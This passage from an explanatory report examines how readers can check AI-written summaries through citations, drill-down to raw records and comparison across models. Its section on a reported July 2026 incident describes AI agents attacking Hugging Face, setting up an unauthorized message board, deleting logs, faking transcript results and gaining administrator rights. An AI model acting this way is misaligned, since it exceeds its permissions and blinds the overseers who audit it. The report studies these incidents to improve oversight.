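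A mark that connects a statement to its basis can mislead readers even without an added explanation. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model repeats the user's question with the key facts marked, then writes out its reasoning and marks each phrase that uses one of those facts. The page shows the marks as coloured highlights.

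To test the effect on readers, Nguyen and colleagues had 63 students judge whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw all their answers with highlights, and the others saw answers from the same pool with the highlights removed. Everyone had at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
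|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were faster and accepted more of the correct answers, but they missed 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% for students without highlights. With about 30 people in each group and widely varying scores, the six-point gain on correct answers may be chance, but the 17-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

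At these rates, highlights raise overall accuracy until about a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, and lower it beyond that. Nguyen and colleagues expect an overall gain on real datasets because models are right most of the time. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, readers with highlights would judge about 830 answers correctly, compared with 785 without, but they would miss 23 of the 50 errors instead of 14. Someone responsible for security would probably prefer to doubt more correct answers and catch the other nine errors.

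The kind of error likely explains why phrase links helped so much with medical notes while highlights did harm here. In the medical summaries, a phrase disagreed with the note, and the link put the two side by side. In an arithmetic problem, the model can take every number correctly from the question and then calculate badly. The highlights would show only that the numbers are right, and a student in a hurry may take that as confirmation of the answer.

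### The argument that links make summaries safer

Designers often justify citations with a simple argument: links make errors visible, so linked summaries are safer. For readers who do open the links, it depends on three premises:

1. The linked passage contains what a reader needs to recognise the error.
2. The reader notices it.
3. The links don't make the reader accept errors that they would otherwise have caught.

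A cited passage most plausibly contains enough to reveal an error when the summary distorts a single fact. In the CSIRO experiment, the kind of support people had made no significant difference to their accuracy on short answers, such as the location of a study. Answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, were harder for everyone. On those, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the three passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People with the passages rejected more of the combined answers than people with the article did. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the passages didn't show whether they were correct.

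A short passage can also be unclear on its own. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the smallest part of a document that accounts for an AI's answer. One such passage, from a police document, named an officer under the heading "Use of force details" but didn't make clear whether he had used force. The study had only eight participants, but they often went back to keyword search when the evidence they were shown was insufficient. A citation should therefore open the passage inside the full document, where the reader can scroll and search.

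A fabricated phrase may have no link, and the reader then has to notice that the link is missing. InkSync, an editing tool described in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026), instead highlights text that seems to introduce new information and prompts the user to verify it, for example with a web search.

With the source passage in view, readers caught most errors. They answered 70% of the tricky questions about medical notes correctly, and in the CSIRO experiment they caught about four in five wrong answers. Someone reading a briefing would probably do worse, because the CSIRO participants knew that their job was to find wrong answers, and those answers were often obviously wrong. On the other hand, the participants in these studies were mostly patients, students and online workers, and Irons and colleagues point out that professionals who care about the data may be less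 willing to accept an AI's explanation.

The benefit may also fade as readers gain practice. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, the raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, quotes no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. A selected passage might therefore help an executive who sees incident records once a week much more than a security analyst who has read them for years.

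*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* argues that readers need to see how a source supports a statement as well as whether it does. In the briefing, one sentence may quote a record, another may count records and a third may draw a conclusion from them. Labeling each sentence by type would show the executive whether to check the context of a quotation, the rule behind a count or the reasoning behind a conclusion. The experiments above didn't test such labels, and the highlighting study is a reason to test them before relying on them.

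The highlighting study is the clearest evidence against the premise that the links do no harm. The evidence for it comes from studies that gave readers text from the source. Phrase links improved answers about faulty summaries, and the quotes in Jain and colleagues' study did no measurable harm when the fact-checker was wrong. In the CSIRO experiment, people with the three passages accepted fewer answers than people with the full article, so the passages don't seem to have made them complacent. But every group in that experiment had some support, so it can't show how many errors people would have caught unaided. Separately, a citation may raise trust among readers who never open it.

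The argument that following a citation helps readers catch errors is therefore strongest when a single passage contradicts the summary and the link opens that passage. It is weaker when a conclusion draws on many records, or when marks confirm the individual parts of a statement but not the statement as a whole.

### What the executive finds in the twelve records

The false sentence in version A is harder to catch than most of those in the experiments. The twelve records contain no approval, but none has a line such as "Nobody approved this access" that would contradict the briefing, so the executive would have to read all twelve to be sure. Some of the faulty medical summaries also went beyond the note, but the reader had to search only about 300 words.

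The page could make the gap easier to see by rearranging the source material. If the incident form has a field for the name of the person who approved the access, the citation could open a table showing that field for each of the twelve records. The executive would then see twelve blanks next to the words "approved maintenance".

An AI explanation could instead discourage readers from checking the source. If asked to justify the sentence, a model might write that the agents were active while IT was updating the servers, and that this is consistent with planned work. All of that could be true, and a busy executive would have little reason to read further.

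The earlier calculation for version A put the chance of noticing the error at 0.7. Suppose, as a rough estimate from the CSIRO figures, that it is 0.81 with source passages and 0.41 with an AI explanation, and the other values stay the same. The executive would then have about a 7% chance of catching the error with passages and about a 3.5% chance with the explanation. Showing the source text would double the chance, but the error would still get through about 93% of the time, mainly because the executive so rarely opens the link.

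## Opening the raw records behind a summary or dashboard

A citation leads only to the passage the summarising system picked. Drill-down should take readers further, level by level, from a summary or total to its raw records. For a claim in the briefing that phishing emails reached 31 people in finance, a citation might open one mail report. Drill-down should open every record used to calculate that figure, and from there the rest of the week's 4,000 records, including those the briefing doesn't mention.

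The idea is older than language models. Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave designers of visual interfaces a rule for large collections: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user sees the entire collection, narrows it down to the items of interest, and then selects an item or a group to see its details. One of his examples, FilmFinder, let people narrow down a collection of films with sliders.

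Shneiderman expected the details to be easy to browse once the user had narrowed the collection to a few dozen items. An AI summary often replaces his overview, but it covers only part of the collection. Someone who zooms in from the summary can then see more detail only about the material the summary includes.

To protect a reader of AI summaries, drill-down has to meet four requirements:

1. Every total breaks down into its records.
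2. The reader can reach records that the summary left out.
3. The route to the records doesn't pass through another AI summary.
4. The system that the records describe can't alter them.

### Breaking down "98% of incidents resolved"

Suppose the briefing comes with a dashboard whose largest figure is "98% of incidents resolved", or 3,920 of the 4,000 records. If the executive clicks on anything, it will probably be the 80 open incidents, since they look like the problem. But the twelve records about the AI agent are all among the 3,920 resolved ones, so the executive can find them only if the records behind the "resolved" figure can be opened too.

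| How the record closed | Records | Flagged by staff | About the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded a fix | 2,900 | 38 | 0 |
| Automatically, after 48 hours without a reply | 900 | 31 | 12 |
| Staff merged it into another record | 120 | 4 | 0 |
| Still open | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| Total | 4,000 | 120 | 12 |

The dashboard counts the first three rows as resolved, but staff recorded a fix for only 2,900 incidents, or 72.5%. Among the 120 flagged records, they recorded a fix for 38, or 32%. The executive can open the 900 records that closed automatically, filter them by the staff flag and get a list of 31, which is within Shneiderman's few dozen. Twelve of those 31 records describe the AI agent.

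The 98% is correct under the dashboard's definition, which counts an incident as resolved if nobody replied to a message about it. A reader who followed a citation for the figure would find the same count, which would confirm it.

The total also depends on which records it includes. In the worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) remove empty and incomplete runs before starting the analysis. That makes sense for comparing models, but in a security log, a record that breaks off halfway may be the most interesting one. A dashboard that excludes such records should show how many there are and let the reader open them.

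Researchers have also used raw records to explain surprising AI test scores. GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, went through the runs and traced the drop to time-outs, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The newer model timed out in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. In another case, described in Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the transcripts showed that GPT-4o was trying to use software packages that its test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised its score from 68.6% to 78%. Both original scores were accurate, but a reader who saw only the totals would probably have blamed too much of the failure on the models' ability.

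### Finding records that the summary left out

If the page with version B also links to the full list of 4,000 records, the executive can find the twelve but still needs a reason to look for them.

The page can show what the briefing doesn't cover. If phishing, logins and equipment account for 3,700 records, a block labelled "300 other records" next to those three topics would show the executive that the briefing leaves out 300 incidents. The staff flag would narrow these down further.

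This works only if the twelve are in that block. If a language model sorted the records by topic and put the twelve under "equipment maintenance", the executive could open the "other" block and find nothing. Keyword search can also miss records. Dubois and colleagues looked for cases in which AI agents had refused a task by searching the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but reading the transcripts revealed clear refusals that were worded differently. An executive who searched for "unauthorised" could miss a record in which an agent "opened additional systems". It would be safer to offer several ways to find records, including some that don't depend on the model, such as filtering by the staff flag, the date or the name of the affected system.

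### What users of VizCopilot found

In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a design that lets users see the material a chatbot didn't use. They added a map of a company's emails, files, messages and calendar entries to a chatbot modelled on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The map groups the items by topic and shows each one as a circle. When the chatbot answers a question, the items it retrieved light up and the rest stay visible. From the map, users can open AI-written summaries of subtopics or switch to a file view to read the items themselves.

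Fourteen people who had used Microsoft 365 Copilot tried a chat-only version first and then VizCopilot. The data came from an invented company with about 1,000 employees and 10,000 items. With the chat-only version, people who wanted to reach the underlying material repeated or reworded their questions, mostly without success. With VizCopilot, they could see at a glance whether the chatbot had retrieved the right topics. If someone asked for everything about marketing and the marketing topic did not light up, they could easily see that the chatbot had missed it. The same display would help with version B, because a reader can notice an unlit topic without knowing what it contains.

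The map helped less when the chatbot retrieved the right material but misread it. The chatbot consistently treated employees with the same name as one person, and the highlighted items looked fine. Ten of the 14 participants noticed the mistake when they looked at the file view.

However, participants also said they had too little support once the tool had opened the right files. They still had to find the relevant part themselves. Some didn't trust the AI summaries that were meant to save them from reading the files, and one wanted the tool to point to the exact file with the answer. People also checked less when a question felt simple, and Lee and colleagues found that this feeling was often mistaken. They suggest highlighting keywords in the files. In the briefing, each incident record could open at the field that matters, such as the name of the person who approved the access, with the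 rest of the record around it.

The study shows that people can catch errors this way. Lee and colleagues analysed what participants said and did, but did not compare how many errors they caught with and without the map. All participants used VizCopilot second. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

### When the route passes through more AI text

In tools that write clinical notes, an AI output can easily pass for a raw record. These tools record a patient's visit, transcribe it and draft the doctor's note. Amazon's HealthScribe links the sentences of the draft to the matching parts of the transcript, and Abridge's tool also lets the doctor play the recording. But the transcript is itself an AI output, produced by speech-recognition software. If the patient said "fifty milligrams" and the software wrote "fifteen", the note and the transcript would agree, and the doctor could find the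 mistake only by listening to the recording. If the hospital deletes recordings soon after the visit, nobody can check the transcript against them later.

Like other citations, these links cover only what the draft includes. The doctor would catch an omitted symptom only by remembering it, reading the whole transcript or replaying the visit.

Designers can build the last step without a language model. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool in which a model fills a table with data from research papers. A text-matching program shows how closely each cell agrees with the paper, and a keyword search brings up the three most relevant paragraphs. Users get an AI explanation only if they request it. In four research projects, users still spent an average of 3 to 13 minutes checking each paper's data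 and changed between 3% and 35% of the values.

Readers can't keep up that pace with the transcripts of AI agents, which record an agent's messages, the tools it used and the results. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Transluce's tool for reading them, Docent, therefore uses language models. In Transluce's documentation, *Docent Agent* explains that a user can ask why one model fails more often than another. The tool selects runs with database queries, has a model read the transcripts and produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim. It also keeps a plan of the steps it took, which shows the inputs, prompts and outputs of each step, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*.

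The plan matters because a step in Docent can cite only what it received directly. For example, a model might write a one-line description of each of the 4,000 incident records, and a second step might group those descriptions into themes. The second step's citations would lead only to the descriptions. If a description reads "routine agent activity", the executive would have to go back another step in the plan to reach the record and find that nobody had approved the access.

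The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a tool that separates recorded facts from a model's judgments. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool places everything that happened in an agent's run on one timeline. Some entries come straight from the log, such as the number of tokens used or a message from the human operator. Others are labels that a language model assigned, such as the kind of work the agent was doing. Both kinds of entry link to the place in the transcript they came from.

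In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, an agent used almost 13 million tokens on a machine-learning paper, 89% of them through 79 helper agents. The tool classifies helpers by the instructions they received, but the researchers point out that a helper may have done something else. A label can also be wrong even if several models agree on it. The researchers warn that tools like theirs could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The briefing's dashboard could make the same separation by marking which columns it copied from the incident form and which a model filled in.

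### Records that the system can't rewrite

A link to the raw records helps readers little if the records are empty or false. Companies can choose how much of an AI agent's work to record. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did*, documentation for a commercial agent platform, lists a mode that keeps the outline of each conversation but not its content. With recording off, no transcript exists. Redpanda also advertises that nobody can change transcripts once the platform has stored them, but that protects only what the platform recorded. In the invented company, neither the AI agent nor the team that runs it should be able to turn off the recording, edit an incident record or mark it as resolved.

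The best-documented test of this requirement comes from a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents coordinated on a message board they had set up without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records.

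Many agents edited or deleted the logs they could reach in their own workspaces. This didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism recorded them. But some agents also learned to tamper with the software that ran their commands, so that these transcripts showed false results. METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, though METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

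Storing the log out of the agent's reach therefore isn't enough if the agent can control what goes into it. For the twelve incidents, the security team could compare the agent's log with the login records of the systems it entered, provided the agent had no control over those systems either.

The reliability of raw records also depends on when they were copied. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted it by July 19. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in a way that mattered, but can't rule it out without an earlier copy.

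### Seventy thousand messages

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on what the company provided. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but METR found the agents behind only three of those in its transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

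OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for the board's address. Some were already in the first set. METR repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. This time, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a likely author. METR concluded that it had transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

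The first 285 transcripts were genuine and relevant, and nothing in them showed that most of the activity was missing. METR found out by comparing them with a second source. The security team could do the same by checking that incident numbers from the company's ticketing system all appear in the list behind the dashboard.

Reading the material was harder than getting it. The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but one person would need almost 15 forty-hour weeks to read the messages and files at 30 seconds each. That doesn't include the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

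The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators also read many messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts, most of which the agents had picked out for them. METR's account of its methods doesn't include the number of messages or transcripts people read.

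METR says the agents' analysis was often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice some errors and expect that others remain. The agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one write-up did not make clear that a deceptive act was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have caught such lies.

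Even investigators with nearly all the raw records learned much of what they know from AI summaries. METR argues that the work would have been impossible in the time available without the summaries, and that seems right. Keeping AI out of the search for relevant records would be unrealistic at this scale. The requirement to avoid AI summaries should apply to the last step, where the reader must be able to open the record itself, whatever a model selects or concludes.

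Readers also need some idea of how well the model selects material. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before building an automated search, then checking some of the results against known correct answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people following up a result can find it more useful to read about five turns on either side of it than the whole transcript. That may be too little in a complicated case like the Hugging Face attack, where METR's investigators struggled to understand excerpts without much more context.

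At two minutes per record, reading all 4,000 records would take 133 hours, but reading the 31 that staff flagged and that closed automatically would take about an hour. Most of the work is in narrowing 4,000 records to 31, and a model that makes a mistake while doing this can remove the twelve records before the executive starts reading. Filtering by the staff flag avoids that risk as long as the model can't change the flag.

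## Comparing summaries of the same material by different models

If the security team gives the same 4,000 incident records to a second language model, it will get a different briefing. The second model may mention records that the first one dropped, or interpret a record differently. Some of these differences are harmless, but others help the executive decide which records to check. Even a reader with access to the raw records needs a reason to open them, such as a topic that appears in only one of the two briefings.

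### Wording, selection and contradiction

Two accurate summaries of the same records can look very different, so the executive needs to know which differences matter.

| Difference | First briefing | Second briefing | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Phishing emails reached 31 people in finance." | "Thirty-one finance employees received phishing emails." | Nothing |
| Selection | No mention of the server rooms | "Two server rooms stood unlocked overnight." | Whether the incident matters |
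| Contradiction | "The missing laptop has an encrypted disk." | "IT hasn't confirmed that the missing laptop's disk is encrypted." | The laptop record |

Summaries of the same material probably differ most often in wording. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 20 questions several times each and compared 60 pairs of answers. The most frequent difference was in wording, with both answers making the same points. Three other types of difference were in the supporting details: one answer gave more of them, gave different ones or explained them at greater length. In the last type, the main answers differed.

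Two summaries can differ in what they include because one is longer. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels in as many paragraphs as needed. GPT 5.4 wrote an average of 1,187 tokens per novel and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 696. The team should therefore set the same word limit for both briefings. Even then, some differences will be random, because a model doesn't choose exactly the same content each time it runs.

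A contradiction is the most useful difference, since at least one of the statements must be wrong. The executive could find out which by checking the laptop record.

Agreement is harder to interpret. It makes a one-off slip less likely, because a second model would rarely invent the same police visit or mistype the same number. But accurate models agree most of the time whether or not they share weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The reader needs to know how often the models go wrong together, and the overall rate of agreement doesn't show that. Agreement can also hide a shared omission, as when two briefings both leave out the twelve records about the AI agent.

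### When both models omit the same item

The errors of two models are independent if an error by one on some item doesn't change the chance that the other makes an error on it. Correlated errors fall on the same items more often than that. Suppose each model omits an item the reader needed with probability p, and the correlation between their omissions is r. A correlation of 0 means that the omissions are independent, and 1 means that both models always omit the same items. Then:

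P(both omit) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two independent models both omit the item. The second is the extra chance due to correlation between their omissions. If p is 0.2, independent models both omit 0.2² = 4% of the items. Models with a correlation of 0.5 both omit 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

The table applies this to the 120 records that security staff flagged, assuming that each briefing omits 24 of them.

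| Correlation | Flagged records that both omit | Share of the first briefing's omissions that the second includes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | About 10 | 60% |
| 0.5 | About 14 | 40% |
| 0.75 | About 19 | 20% |
| 1 | 24 | 0% |

The security team can estimate the correlation between the two summaries' omissions in its own briefings. Suppose staff check both summaries against the 120 flagged records and find that each omits 24, including 14 that both omit. The correlation is then (14/120 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.48. The team should repeat the check over several weeks, because 14 shared omissions are too few for a precise estimate.

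Two models' omissions can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because some records are easier to miss than others. Suppose 100 of the flagged records are obvious and each model omits 10% of them, while 20 are obscure and each model omits 70%. Each model then omits 24 records in all. If neither model's choices influence the other's, both will omit about one obvious record and ten obscure ones. That overlap of 11 records, instead of the 5 expected if all records were equally easy to miss, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the records about the AI agent are among the obscure ones, both models will omit any given one of them 49% of the time, compared with an average of 9% for all flagged records.

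Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems use several separately written programs that do the same job and vote on the result, in the hope that their bugs will differ. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases much more often than independent programs would have.

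### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. Using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they examined the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
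|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistake when both err, whereas r in the formula describes whether they err on the same items, so these percentages are not values of r. For the briefing, their measure is more informative about distortions than about omissions. If both models misread the laptop record in the same way, the executive will see no contradiction between the two pages.

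Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer modestly more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing a second model from another developer is therefore sensible, but it removes only some of the shared errors.

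Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and that hard questions explained little of this trend. To measure similarity, they calculated how often two models agree, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided the result by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The measure also accounts for how much probability each model gave to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band.

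Both studies used multiple-choice tests, and most of the models are now old. If the trend has continued, current models share more of their mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the greater overlap for a reader. If two models each omit 20% of items, with a correlation of 0.3 between their omissions, 8.8% of items are missing from both summaries. With two better models that each omit 10%, that share falls to 6.4%, even if the correlation rises to 0.6. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers also found the best applicants most often when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix. The security team should therefore probably choose the two best models available from different developers, rather than a weaker model because it is different.

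### Shared documents and shared instructions

Shared source material can make models' summaries overlap more than a shared developer does. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of how a false passage affects debates among three AI agents. On 114 ethics questions, the agents got 87.7% right without the passage, 71.9% when one agent had it, and 55.3% when all three did. Unlike models that write separate briefings, these agents could persuade each other, but the result still shows why it matters whether every model reads the same false text. If someone filed the AI agent's activity on a form titled "maintenance", both briefings may call it maintenance, even if different companies built the models.

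The same applies to any step that comes before the summary. If one search tool picks 500 of the 4,000 records and passes them to both models, neither can mention the other 3,500. Two models told to "leave out routine maintenance" may also both drop the twelve records because of that instruction. Each model should therefore get the full set of records, and the team could vary the wording of the prompt as long as both versions ask for the same kind of briefing.

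Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) describes an "AI council", a prompt or workflow in which AI takes on several roles, such as a sceptic, an accessibility reviewer and a citation checker, before a final role combines their comments. This can raise objections that a single answer would not include. But if one model plays all the roles, every role relies on the same training and the same documents, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a statement is true.

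### Do models choose the same content?

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) directly measured what 13 models leave out of summaries, which multiple-choice tests can't show. The models summarised medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at five lengths, from 10 to 200 words. The researchers drew up questions that these summaries usually answer, such as what condition a trial treated, and split the answers found in each source document into single claims. They recorded which claims each summary included.

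Repeated summaries by the same model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families. The larger and newer models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini, which fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found in test answers. The models' choices only weakly matched experts' ratings of importance, so several models can agree on a selection that a human reader would not have made.

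*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) similarly found that all the models it tested tended to focus on different news events than human summarisers did. Neither study shows that the humans were right in each case. Still, comparing models with people matters more for the executive than comparing models with each other, because two briefings that select the same points may both omit what the security staff would have put first.

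Different models may also give extra weight to the same parts of a text, though studies disagree about which parts. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), every model's summaries matched the beginning of the source slightly better than the middle or the end. In a study by Hicke and colleagues, nine models summarising novels put more weight on the ends of the books than Wikipedia's editors did. The studies used texts of very different lengths and types, which may explain the disagreement. To guard against either bias, the security team could give the second model the records in a different order, so that Wednesday's incidents aren't in the middle both times.

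The closest evidence on choosing a few items from many comes from the hiring simulation, in which each employer used a language model to rank 60 applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance of getting no interviews (0.75^20). When 20 employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got none. Any sensible employer would probably have rejected some of these applicants, so the 20% is not an error rate. But it shows that adding more models may do little for an item that most models rank low.

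### Voting discards the useful disagreement

A claim can be wrong even when most of three or more summaries agree on it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on legal questions. The vote was correct on 84.3% of them, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so wrong answers often won the vote.

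At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no vote could pick out the correct answer. A reader who can open the source could settle many of the disagreements between models, although 15 models would produce far too many to check. Two or three summaries are more practical, and a point that only one of them makes deserves attention. A majority rule would delete such points. If only one of three briefings mentions the AI agent, the executive needs to see that briefing.

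### What readers do with conflicting answers

Lee and colleagues also tested how people respond to several AI answers. Their 252 participants first answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" They then read one, two or three passages that they were told an AI had written. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The participants could not search for more information.

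Most people adopted the answer that the passages agreed on, even when it was wrong. Of the 16 people who first answered correctly and then read two or three passages naming Germany, 15 switched to Germany. When one of three passages named the United Kingdom, 11 of 16 switched. These groups are small, and the study can't show that agreement made the wrong answer more convincing, because all three people who first answered correctly and then read a single wrong passage also switched.

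Conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. After adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages, Lee and colleagues found that conflict improved scores on questions about the content among people who read two passages, but had no significant effect among those who read three. Several participants wrote that the conflict made them stop and think. Some who read three passages counted how many gave each answer, including one who was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

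Other participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that matched what they already believed. None of these is a good way to decide whether someone approved an AI agent's access. The experiment used one question and passages that researchers had edited from a single 2023 model's output, so it is weak evidence of how an executive would read two long briefings by different companies' models. It does suggest that a conflict makes people more careful but doesn't help them decide which side to believe. The display should therefore put the relevant record next to each contradiction.

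### Matching two summaries fact by fact

Few executives will compare two 400-word pages line by line every Monday. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that does much of this work for lawyers. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines each. The system works in three steps:

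1. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript and records the page and line numbers for each.
2. A language model checks each summary against this list and marks every fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
3. The page shows the two summaries side by side, with the list of facts on the left.

The page highlights facts in green if both summaries include them, blue if only the first does, and yellow if only the second does. It also lists facts missing from both. When the lawyer points to a fact in one summary, the page highlights the matching text in the other. Clicking the fact's citation opens the supporting lines of testimony.

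The colours help the lawyer look past differences in wording and see what each summary includes or leaves out. Contradictions are harder to show. If one summary said that an insurance policy was worth $10 million and the other said $1 million, a system that matched them as the same topic might colour both green. The prototype partly deals with this by comparing each summary with the facts on the list and recommending a second look where a summary differs from the list.

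The list of missing facts is drawn from the transcript, so it can show omissions that comparing the two summaries would not. But a language model also wrote that list, and a fact it failed to extract does not appear anywhere on the page. In the prototype, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes both summaries, one prompted for brevity and the other for completeness, and Claude 3 Haiku does the checking. All three outputs therefore depend on one developer's models, though Farzi and colleagues say the system can use any model. They did not test whether lawyers catch more errors with the system.

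Matching also adds errors. Hicke and colleagues had models match summary sentences to the chapters of four novels and compared the results with those of two human experts. On a scale where 100 means no missed or false matches, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88, and a method that compared words scored 22.

The weekly briefing could avoid much of this problem because its records are numbered. If every sentence in both briefings cites its records, a simple program can sort the flagged records by whether both briefings, only one or neither cites them. It can also show sentences that cite the same record side by side. The executive would still have to judge whether the sentences conflict, but would not rely on a language model to choose which ones to compare.

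### Products that put several models on one page

Two companies have each released a feature called Model Council that runs the same question through models from different developers. The two versions show the results differently.

Microsoft offers this kind of comparison in Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from the web and a company's documents. Researcher sends the question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what is unique to each. The feature is part of an early-access programme.

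Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched its version in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends each question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model, the "chair", combines their answers into one. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that the chair adjusts for conflicts between the answers and shows where the models agreed and differed.

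A merged answer is quicker to read, but it can hide the disagreement that made the comparison worthwhile. Suppose one briefing says that the AI agent opened additional systems "during approved maintenance", another says "during maintenance", and a third says that the records contain no approval. A chair looking for common ground might write that the agent opened the systems "during maintenance". That wording is close to two of the three briefings, but it doesn't mention the lack of a recorded approval, which is the only point that would make the executive act. Thomson Reuters warns that agreement in such systems can be dangerous and recommends designing them to preserve disagreement.

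The chair may also favour some models over others, because it may miss misreadings that it shares with them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

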